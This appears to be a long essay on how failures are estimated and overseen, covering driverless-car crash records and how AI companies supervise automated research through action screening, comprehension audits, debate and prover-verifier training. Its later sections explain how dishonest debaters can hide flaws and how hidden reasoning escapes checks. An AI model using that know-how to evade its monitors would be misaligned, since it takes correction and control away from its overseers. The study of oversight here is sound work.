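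The other kind fits a statistical curve to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extends it to the rare event, without needing an input that causes the event. Both kinds did better than ordinary sampling in Wu and Hilton's tests, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling depends on finding the kinds of input that cause the event, so a tester who never thought of the phrase, or whose search program never found it, would report a rate that was much too low. Extending a curve avoids this problem only if rare failures follow the same pattern as ordinary behaviour, and KataGo's mistakes about rings suggest that they may not.

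In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues repeatedly sampled full-sized models' replies to a limited set of requests and estimated how likely each request was to produce a dangerous reply, such as help with making a chemical weapon. Most requests almost never did, but a few were much more likely to. As the set of requests grew, the highest of these probabilities rose in a regular way, so the researchers could extend the trend to sets they had not tested. Their forecasts worked for sets up to a thousand times larger. Such a forecast could warn a company that a model with no failures in a small trial will probably fail once millions of people use it. However, it assumes that later requests come from the same source as the early ones, and a forecast based on a thousand requests reaches only a million, which a popular chatbot can receive in minutes.

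### Writing down what counts as a failure

The property that failed in 35 ACAS Xu networks shows how hard it is to specify even simple behaviour. Katz and colleagues required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option when the intruder is distant and slow. After finding the violations, they decided that the requirement was at fault rather than the networks. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so a drone that is already turning may be told to keep turning. Katz and colleagues may well be right, but the proof could show only that the networks violated the requirement, and people had to decide which of the two to change.

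Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the specification and the model of the surroundings. The absence of crashes is easy to specify because nearly everyone agrees that a program should not crash. But a photo library that turned every picture upside down could still satisfy a theorem that it never crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such mistakes logic bugs, which are violations of the implicit rules for how software should work. Tools that look for crashes rarely find them, and a rule must be written down before anyone can prove that a program obeys it.

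The ACAS Xu proofs, like the Riemann proof, count against Hankins's second step. People can rule out a particular failure without understanding the method if they can specify exactly which outputs would be catastrophic for which inputs, and a program can check the whole range of those inputs. To rule out a mid-air collision, they also need an exact account of how the drone, its sensors and the intruder behave, and the proof holds only where that account is accurate. Engineers can write such an account because they understand flight, even though they don't understand the network's weights.

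This works for ACAS Xu because its inputs are already distances, angles and speeds, whereas a platform alarm's inputs are pictures. The railway can easily require that the alarm sound whenever more than 200 people are present, but a verifier needs that requirement in terms of pixels. Writing it exactly would take a method for counting people from pixels, which is the task the network was trained for, and anyone who had such a method would hardly need the network. Driverless cars have the same difficulty with pedestrians, which is one reason the case for their safety depends so heavily on the miles they have driven.

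## How driverless cars and human drivers fail and recover

The last two steps of Hankins's argument are that machines fail suddenly and catastrophically, and that people often make small or correctable mistakes. Driving is a good test of both claims because people and machines now drive on the same streets. Waymo, a sister company of Google, provides more than half a million driverless taxi rides a week. Its driving software combines learned networks with conventional code.

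A crash rate covers only part of what worried Hankins, so it helps to compare driverless cars and human drivers on five measures: frequency (how often they crash), severity (how much harm a crash does), warning (whether smaller failures come first), correlation (whether many fail together) and repair (how easily someone can correct a known fault).

### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes over that distance with the number it would expect from average human drivers. It publishes the differences and percentages, which imply roughly these counts:

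| Kind of crash | Waymo's cars | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties. Waymo's figures come from the crash reports that federal rules require, and include crashes that were the other driver's fault. In the human figures, the company gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. It also raises the human injury rate, because roughly 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without this increase, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The airbag and serious-injury figures don't include that adjustment.

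Waymo did the analysis itself, but its researchers had published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data. The main weakness is that the benchmark averages everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober and attentive driver. Nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. The age of the cars seems to matter less. A 25-million-mile study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo found that Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models.

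The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, independently checked Waymo's crash record. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. There were 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. The results varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study relied on mileage that Waymo volunteered, but it supports the company's main claim.

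Waymo's crashes were also milder. About one in 18 of the human injury crashes was serious or fatal, compared with about one in 60 of Waymo's. Waymo's ratio is based on only three serious crashes, so it could easily change, and it is lower partly because the cars sometimes travel empty. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, where its crash rate was only 48 percent lower than that of human drivers. At junctions, where people often hit each other from the side, it was 96 percent lower. On this evidence, the machine's mistakes are both rarer and less serious than people's, the opposite of what Hankins expected.

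A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 comes closer to what he feared. A human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a Waymo rival, and did not stop. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact, and the car pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Few people would have driven on with someone under the car. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year.

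### Deaths

Deaths are too rare for the record to show much about how often driverless cars kill people. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far the cars would need to travel to demonstrate their safety. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars' death rate was 20 percent lower than that of human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same hundred cars.

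Waymo has now driven almost exactly the first of those distances, but one of its cars has been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo did nothing wrong, but the death still belongs in a comparison with human drivers, because the human death rate also includes deaths in crashes that another driver caused. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, so it counts them together with serious injuries.

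The wait may be much shorter than 500 years, because a large improvement is easier to detect than a small one. At RAND's death rate for human drivers, 440 million miles of driving would cause about 4.8 deaths on average, with less than a 5 percent chance of one or none. If Waymo's cars cut deaths by 82 percent, as they have cut injury crashes, they would average about 0.9 deaths over that distance, with roughly a four-in-five chance of one or none. This is only a rough guide, since RAND's rate covers the whole country and all kinds of road.

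Waymo's benchmark, by contrast, leaves out freeways because the company's cars have driven too few miles on them. The 82 percent figure therefore doesn't cover the roads where Waymo had its most worrying failures of 2026.

### Failing in the same place

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Such a recall can be a software update or a limit on where the cars go, so the cars may not have to return to a garage. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July.

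The same kind of failure returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall documents list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Three cars entered a single closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides across the country.

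Nobody was hurt in any of these incidents, so they were not abrupt failures. They gave six months of warning before any serious harm, and the regulator acted on it. But the cars evidently did not treat the closed lanes as closed, so the warning depended on people outside the car noticing and reporting the incidents. IIHS found that the federal reporting system is inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers that figure.

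Three cars entering one closure is a correlated failure, and the recall in November covered all 4,488 cars in the fleet. Over its whole record, Waymo has had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have. If a faulty update caused a fifth of its cars to have one injury crash each, it would cancel that benefit, possibly in an afternoon. Nothing like this has happened, and a company can reduce the risk by sending an update to a few cars first. But the average record over 271 million miles can't show how likely such a failure is.

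On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went out across much of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm this. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day. But so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

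Suppose ten people can each answer one request a minute from confused cars. They can easily handle five requests a minute. If a power cut raises the number to thirty, the queue grows by twenty cars a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait half an hour. Human backup that works well for one confused car is therefore much less useful when a single event confuses all the cars.

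Human drivers have correlated failures too. Fog causes pile-ups, and drunk driving peaks on the same few nights each year. People also have similar eyesight and habits of attention, so drivers everywhere pull out in front of motorcycles they looked at but failed to notice. But roads, laws and other drivers have had a century to adapt to these shared weaknesses, and human drivers don't all acquire a new one overnight, as a fleet of driverless cars can from a software update.

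### One update for every car

Because driverless cars in a fleet run the same software, a repair can spread to all of them, just as a fault can. One Waymo car crashed while following a police officer's hand signals at a junction, after something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo changed the software, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the update was complete on 6 November, almost two weeks before the company filed the recall. A human driver who made this mistake might have learned from it, but other drivers would not have.

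An update can reach every car in a fleet without fixing the fault. Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights, sometimes after slowing or stopping. In November 2025 the company finished installing an update across its fleet to correct this. A year later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the update. Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta had recorded six (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Waymo replied that it had not received a school-bus citation since March.

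The construction closures follow the same pattern, with a recall in June and more incidents in October. In late November the company was still working on a remedy and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. This resembles the attempts to repair KataGo, which learned in training to deal with the rings and then lost to new ones. The comparison may be unfair to Waymo, because its software also contains rules that engineers can edit directly. But according to Claims Journal, Waymo's public explanation was only that a car may enter a closed lane in unusual circumstances and keep driving in it. That describes the failure but not its cause, and engineers who don't know the cause can't be sure that a fix covers every version of the problem.

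Frequent updates also make the safety record harder to interpret. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that the technology may have changed since it drove many of those miles. Waymo replies that pooling versions is normal in safety research, that recent miles make up a larger share of the total, and that it tests every new version before release. These points are reasonable, but they mean that confidence in today's software rests partly on Waymo's internal tests.

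Human drivers improve much more slowly. In the United States, deaths per mile have fallen by more than three quarters since the mid-1960s, but mostly because of seat belts, better cars, safer roads and laws against drunk driving. Individual drivers learn from experience, but what they have learned is lost when they stop driving. Teenagers replace them, and have about three times as many fatal crashes per mile as drivers over 20.

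### Who catches a human mistake

Hankins was right that people recover from most of their mistakes. In the early 2000s, researchers at Virginia Tech put cameras and sensors in 100 cars and recorded about two million miles of ordinary driving. They counted 69 crashes, some of them very minor, and 761 near-crashes, in which somebody had to brake or swerve hard to avoid a crash. That is about eleven near-crashes for every crash. But the person who made the mistake didn't always correct it, since the count includes cases where another driver got out of the way. Waymo's published comparison counts crashes but not near-crashes, so it doesn't give an equivalent ratio.

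Airlines have better data on smaller mistakes. In a Line Operations Safety Audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit on ordinary flights and notes every error the crew make, on the understanding that nobody will get into trouble. Researchers at the University of Texas developed the method in the 1990s, and in 2006 Ashleigh Merritt and James Klinect summarised the results from thousands of flights. Crews made at least one error on about 80 percent of flights, and the average was about three per flight. Roughly three quarters of the errors had no consequences, while the rest led to another error or left the aircraft in a less safe condition, such as flying too fast on the approach.

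About three quarters of the pilots' errors were harmless, but crews dealt with only about 55 percent of their errors and failed to notice or respond to the rest. At least 20 of every 100 errors were therefore harmless even though nobody did anything about them. Flying has wide safety margins, and an aircraft that is slightly too high with ten minutes to go is usually in no danger. Only about one airline flight in several million ends in a fatal accident, so at three errors a flight there are roughly ten million errors for every such accident.

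When flight crews catch an error, they usually have help. A second pilot checks what the first has entered, checklists make both of them look again, and controllers on the ground hear the wrong altitude read back. Automatic alarms also help. Crews often have time as well, since minutes may pass between setting the wrong altitude and reaching it. A driver on a freeway has no colleague or checklist and covers about 95 feet every second. How easily an error can be corrected depends at least as much on the help and time available as on whether a person or a machine made it.

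The arrangements can also fail. On 27 March 1977, in fog on the island of Tenerife, the captain of a KLM jumbo jet began his take-off without the permission that procedure required, while another jumbo was still on the runway. Seconds before the crash, his flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear. The captain, one of the airline's most senior instructors, said it was and carried on. The collision killed 583 people. Airlines later trained junior crew to challenge captains and captains to listen, a repair that no individual could have made alone.

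Ordinary drivers can cause catastrophes too. In February 2001 a man fell asleep at the wheel near Selby in northern England. His car left the motorway and ended up on a railway line, where a passenger train hit it and then ran into a freight train. Ten people died. Sleepiness gives some warning, but only the driver could notice it, and he kept driving.

Putting this together with Waymo's record gives the following comparison:

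| Measure | Human drivers | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | About 3.8 injury crashes per million miles | About 0.7 |
| Severity | About 1 injury crash in 18 is serious or fatal | About 1 in 60, but from only three serious crashes, and with too few miles to compare deaths |
| Warning | About 11 near-crashes for every crash, which mostly go unrecorded | Months of harmless incidents before the freeway bar, which people noticed and the cars did not |
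| Correlation | Mostly separate failures, apart from shared causes such as fog and alcohol | Thousands of cars can make the same mistake, sometimes at the same time |
| Repair | Each driver learns alone, while laws and roads improve over decades | One update reaches every car, but faults with school buses and closed lanes came back |

Driverless cars fail less often than human drivers and, as far as anyone can tell, less severely, but their failures are clearly more correlated. Their advantage in warning and repair depends on whether somebody collects the warnings and finds the cause. Hankins's contrast between catastrophic machines and forgiving people does not fit this record, but his worry still applies to the narrower case of one mistake that thousands of cars make together.

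### Whether the comparison is fair to machines

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics hold automated decisions in general to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Judges give reasons for a sentence, but nobody expects them to describe the brain processes that produced it, and juries usually give no reasons at all.

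The reasons people do give are often wrong. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent chose the pair furthest to the right, and only 12 percent chose the pair furthest to the left. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings. None mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Claude similarly described carrying the one in a sum it had done another way.

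Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining what something does by its physics, by its design, and by treating it as an agent with beliefs and aims. We normally explain each other's actions in the third way ("she braked because she thought the child would run out"), and Zerilli and colleagues think such explanations should generally be enough for algorithms too.

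Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended the double standard in a 2022 reply. They argue that some situations, including some in automated transport, call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. The freeway closures suggest why they may be right. "The car thought the lane was open" is an explanation of Dennett's third kind, and a court would usually accept such an explanation from a human driver. But Waymo's engineers can't learn from it whether the software missed the cones, detected them but misjudged what they meant, or relied on an out-of-date map. Each of these faults needs a different repair, which has to work in thousands of cars. A human driver's explanation only has to help other people decide whom to blame, because correcting the mistake is up to the driver.

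If regulators had kept Waymo's cars off the streets until somebody could explain them, there would have been several hundred more injury crashes, by Waymo's estimate. Waymo cites a later RAND study, which found that releasing cars that are only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument assumes that the cars are already safer, which regulators could have learned only by letting some of them drive. It also supports requiring better evidence of safety rather than better explanations. Requiring every company to report its mileage would cost little and would let outsiders check the safety of cars they do not understand.

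Reimer wants a higher standard of results as well. He thinks human drivers are a reasonable starting point, but that if robotaxis are to expand, "it's gotta be magnitudes safer". One reason to agree with him is that a fleet only slightly safer than people on average has little benefit to weigh against the risk that many of its cars could fail at once.

### Familiarity in place of comprehension

Zerilli and colleagues are right that we do not understand human drivers in the way that Hankins wanted people to understand machines. But we can often predict when they will fail, which is part of comprehension, even though we can't say how their brains do the driving. We know that people drive badly when they are drunk, tired, very young or reading a message. Legislators used crash statistics to set alcohol limits, and didn't have to know how alcohol affects the neurons involved in steering a car.

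Driving tests also rely on this familiarity. An examiner watches a 17-year-old for less than an hour, on a few streets and in that day's weather, which covers a tiny part of what the new driver will meet. This is enough because the examiner has spent a lifetime among people and can assume that anyone who stops correctly at a red light also knows what a row of cones means. No examiner checks whether a candidate can remember a police officer who has disappeared behind a passing van. Waymo had to issue a recall over a very similar failure, in a car with far more driving experience than any person.

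A person who can drive across a city in heavy traffic can nearly always recognise a closed lane, so the first ability is good evidence of the second. In a learned system, the two abilities may have little to do with each other. People who judge a driverless car by how well it handles traffic are therefore relying on experience with human drivers that does not apply to it.

Even with people, familiarity is not a complete substitute for comprehension. It works for common failures, which people have had many chances to see. But the KLM captain was experienced and highly respected, and nobody who knew him would have predicted that he would take off without permission. This limit is also why crews and airlines add a second pilot instead of relying on their knowledge of the first.

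People can become familiar with machines as well. After a year of incidents, California's regulators know that Waymo's cars have trouble with construction closures, school buses and police officers directing traffic, and they learned this without seeing the software's weights. Reimer thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about such limits, since people accept a technology more readily when they understand where it fails. But a new version of the software may lose an old weakness and gain one that nobody has seen, so regulators' familiarity with the cars goes out of date. Examiners who test teenagers don't have this problem, because human drivers will fail next year in much the same ways as they do now.

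## How AI laboratories oversee work they no longer fully follow

Researchers at AI companies have even less time to get to know the systems they oversee. A new model may replace the last one within months, and models now do much of the work of building their successors. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which may count more strictly, puts Claude's share above 80 percent in May 2026 and in the low single digits before February 2025.

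Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1 percent early in the year (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, 2026). Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves.

About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time that month. A screening system examined each of more than a billion actions before an agent could carry it out, and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. A person who spent one second on each action would need almost 32 years without sleep, so software has to do nearly all the screening. An overseer can't tell from the number of blocked actions how many harmful ones got through.

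METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the study found capabilities advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that study, estimates that doubling the pace would take roughly a tenfold increase in each researcher's output, because computing power also limits progress and the easy discoveries run out. She compares this increase to living ten days for every day that passes outside. The comparison does not extend to oversight, because a researcher who approves ten days' work in a day still has only one day to read it.

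Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Losing track

Some of the people responsible for this work say they no longer follow it. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes two more people, both at OpenAI. Daniel Selsam wrote that researchers were "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of model-driven research, and that he barely looked at raw code. A pseudonymous researcher, roon, said that staff had no real choice but to ask one copy of the model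 Astra to read another's output. People had still been reading the code a generation or so earlier.

Three remarks are too few to generalize from, and the companies' statistics are hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year ago. In May, Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. But a Claude model judged the sessions, and it counted a success only if the person hadn't needed to correct anything. People may be making fewer corrections because Claude makes fewer mistakes or because they read less of its work.

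### Too much to read, or too hard to understand

An overseer can lose track of work for two reasons. There may be too much of it to read, even though any part would make sense to someone who read it. Or it may be too hard for the overseer to judge even after reading all of it.

In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. If each fix took 15 minutes to check, checking them all would take 200 hours, or five working weeks. More reviewers or a slower pace would solve this problem of volume. The Riemann proof was both long and hard to understand. Rewriting it removed most of the length, but mathematicians still had to work out why the central estimate was true.

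Bodkin and colleagues argue that volume will overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. Their argument is convincing for code. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as code written by people, including in being clear enough for another engineer to build on, and the company already calls human review a bottleneck.

Research is a less clear case. In another experiment, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on the open problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Results were scored on a scale where 0 percent meant that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100 percent meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23 percent in a week, while the agents reached 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work.

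People could check the score without following those 800 hours of work because they had fixed the scoring rule in advance. But the result did not carry over cleanly to the large models the company sells, and even someone who had read every line of the agents' work might not have predicted that.

### Examining the people instead of the code

Companies usually test what a team has built. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether the team understands it. Their comprehension audit works like this:

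1. Independent auditors spend months inside a company, learning its systems and following its projects.
2. They choose a contribution, such as a change to how a model trains, either at random or because something suggests that nobody read it carefully.
3. They study it, then call in the people responsible at short notice for an oral examination of perhaps ninety minutes.
4. The team answers without AI help, though its members may use AI to find and display their work. For each important aspect, at least one person has to be able to explain it.
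5. The auditors grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. They look for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it, and not only on the night before the meeting.
6. After a failure, the company pauses every release that depends on the work until the team has filled the gap. The team can appeal, but the pause stays in force meanwhile.

The team must thoroughly understand the design, the software's behaviour and the reasons for its choices, but needs only good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. It doesn't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, beyond what the industry generally knows. Every team would fail without this exemption, but it means that the audits cover the code and experiments that produce the learned method and not the method itself.

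The number of audits needed can be calculated in the same way as for aircraft tests. If 25 percent of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If 5 percent would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. If a company passed all 17, an overseer could be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 16 percent of its contributions would fail. Random audits can therefore detect a general loss of understanding, which is the main reason Bodkin and colleagues want them. But they would probably miss one dangerous contribution among a thousand.

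No company has tried the idea. The proposed pilot would involve at least 22 audits over three months and take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps in understanding, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too weak to expose the gaps.

They do have evidence that human attention is thinning out. They examined code changes in open-source projects from 224 organisations, comparing early 2024 with the three quarters to June 2026:

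| | Early 2024 | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes without detected AI use that another person reviewed | About 80% | About 80% |
| Changes from accounts submitting in bulk that another person reviewed | About 50% | Below 30% |
| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines, no detected AI use | 100 (index) | 46 |
| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines, detected AI use | 100 (index) | 36 |

The fall for the bulk accounts is smaller, to about 40 percent, among projects that were active throughout. The typical regular contributor's output nearly tripled. Multiplying that by the fall in comments gives about as many comments per contributor as before, or slightly more. The calculation is rough, because it combines a median with pooled rates, but it suggests that reviewers were as busy as ever and had more code to cover, which fits the argument about volume. However, fewer comments could also mean cleaner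 code, and these projects may not resemble work inside Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Ironies of automation

Giving people time to review work won't be enough if they have lost the ability to review it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how this happens in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

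Automation makes it harder for a person to take over. Skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years only watching may perform like a beginner when something goes wrong. Emergencies also demand more skill than ordinary operation because the problem is unusual. And an operator who runs a plant by hand knows its current state, while someone who has to take over suddenly does not, because that knowledge takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

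Even a motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that decides faster than a person and takes more into account, because the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

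Her final irony was that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice. The first operators of an automated plant had learned by running it manually, but their successors would not have that experience. AI companies are at a similar stage. Their senior staff learned to judge code by writing it, but one Anthropic employee had not written any for about five months.

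In 2026, Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. Those with AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they weren't significantly faster. The developers were learning a new skill, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly experts lose one they already have.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift or, if that seemed laughable, having them practice on a simulator. But she warned that simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults. Comprehension audits might give researchers a reason to keep in practice. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

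### Two models before a judge

Practice won't help overseers judge work that was always beyond them. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed overseeing such work through debate between AI systems. Two models defend opposite answers to a question in short turns, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the models for winning.

Suppose two models debate a 10,000-line program. One argues that it is safe, and the other that it can lose customers' data. The second must point to where this could happen, so it names a function. The first replies about that function, and after a few turns they disagree about ten lines that the judge can read. The proposal depends on lies being easier to expose than to defend. In an idealised mathematical version with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only one short line of argument can settle questions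 as hard as who wins a complicated board game, because the debaters play out a single game and the judge doesn't have to consider the others.

Experiments with real models have been encouraging when the judge lacks information. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60 to 88 percent, and that of weaker models acting as judges from 48 to 76 percent. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in the same year that debate helped weaker models on tasks of this sort, but that results were mixed when the judge had all the information and was only less capable, which is the situation that matters most here. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

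### A flaw that nobody can find

Debate fails if the honest side knows that an argument is wrong but can't say where. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this *obfuscated-arguments problem* in 2020, after testing debates between people.

Suppose one debater claims that 8,051 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor no larger than 89, so the debater offers nine supporting claims: there is no factor from 2 to 9, none from 10 to 19, and so on up to 80 to 89. The honest debater knows from a quick test that 8,051 isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, so it doesn't show which of the nine claims is false. An honest debater who challenges one at random has a one-in-nine chance of picking the false claim, which is the last one, because 8,051 = 83 × 97.

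With a number this small, the honest debater could try every factor. With a suitable 600-digit number, the known methods would take far too long. The dishonest debater doesn't have to know where the flaw is either, since the argument needs only enough steps to hide it. (A judge who understood the quick test could use that instead, but most disputes have no such test.)

The judge can't accept the objection that there must be a mistake somewhere without making sound arguments lose, because a dishonest debater could say the same about any long, correct argument. But rejecting the objection lets unsound arguments win.

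In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate that doesn't require anyone to find the flaw. A *prover* divides the claim into smaller ones, and an *estimator* gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim.

In the example, the estimator could give each of the nine claims a probability of 8/9. That would mean one false claim on average, so the judge has no reason to accept that the number is prime. To show that the estimates are wrong, the prover would have to predict better than the estimator which ranges contain no factor, which would require knowing something about where the factor is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing as its opponent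 uses, whereas in the earlier kind of debate it might have needed vastly more.

The main assumption is that true claims have *stable* arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of their steps. If an argument has 100 independent steps that must all hold, and each has a probability of 99.9 percent, the conclusion has a probability of about 90 percent. If each step has a probability of 99 percent, that drops to about 37 percent. The outcome of a debate about that argument would depend on differences too small for anyone to estimate reliably. A conclusion that rests on several independent kinds of evidence is safer, because it can still hold if one of them is in doubt. Long mathematical proofs are unstable in this sense, but a proof checker can verify them. Nobody knows how many of the questions that matter to an AI company, such as whether a new model is safe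 to release, have stable arguments.

### Accuracy and legibility

As an alternative to debate, a company can train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school maths problems. When they first trained a model only to get the right answers, its accuracy improved but its explanations became harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors checking its solutions as they did checking those of a less heavily trained model.

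They then used a *prover–verifier game*. A small model, the verifier, learned to judge whether solutions were correct. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. Another prover produced convincing wrong solutions so that the verifier would learn to reject them. Over several rounds, people also became better at checking the helpful prover's work, although only the small model had checked solutions during training.

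In a 2024 experiment, training a model to give legible answers improved its accuracy about half as much as training it only to give right answers. For example, if training for right answers alone had raised a model's score from 60 to 80 percent, training for legible answers would have raised it to about 70. The problems in the experiment are trivial for current models, so the fraction may be quite different now. But the reason for a trade-off remains, because a model that has to convince a weaker checker can't use a method the checker can't follow, even if the method is right.

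Legibility training also works only on what a model writes down. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Reasons that cannot be put into words

Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that some good reasons cannot be put into words. An engineer who has watched hundreds of training runs may correctly sense from the shape of a graph that one is about to fail, without being able to explain how. Chess players and radiologists have such intuitions too, and a model that has learned from a million runs could have many of them.

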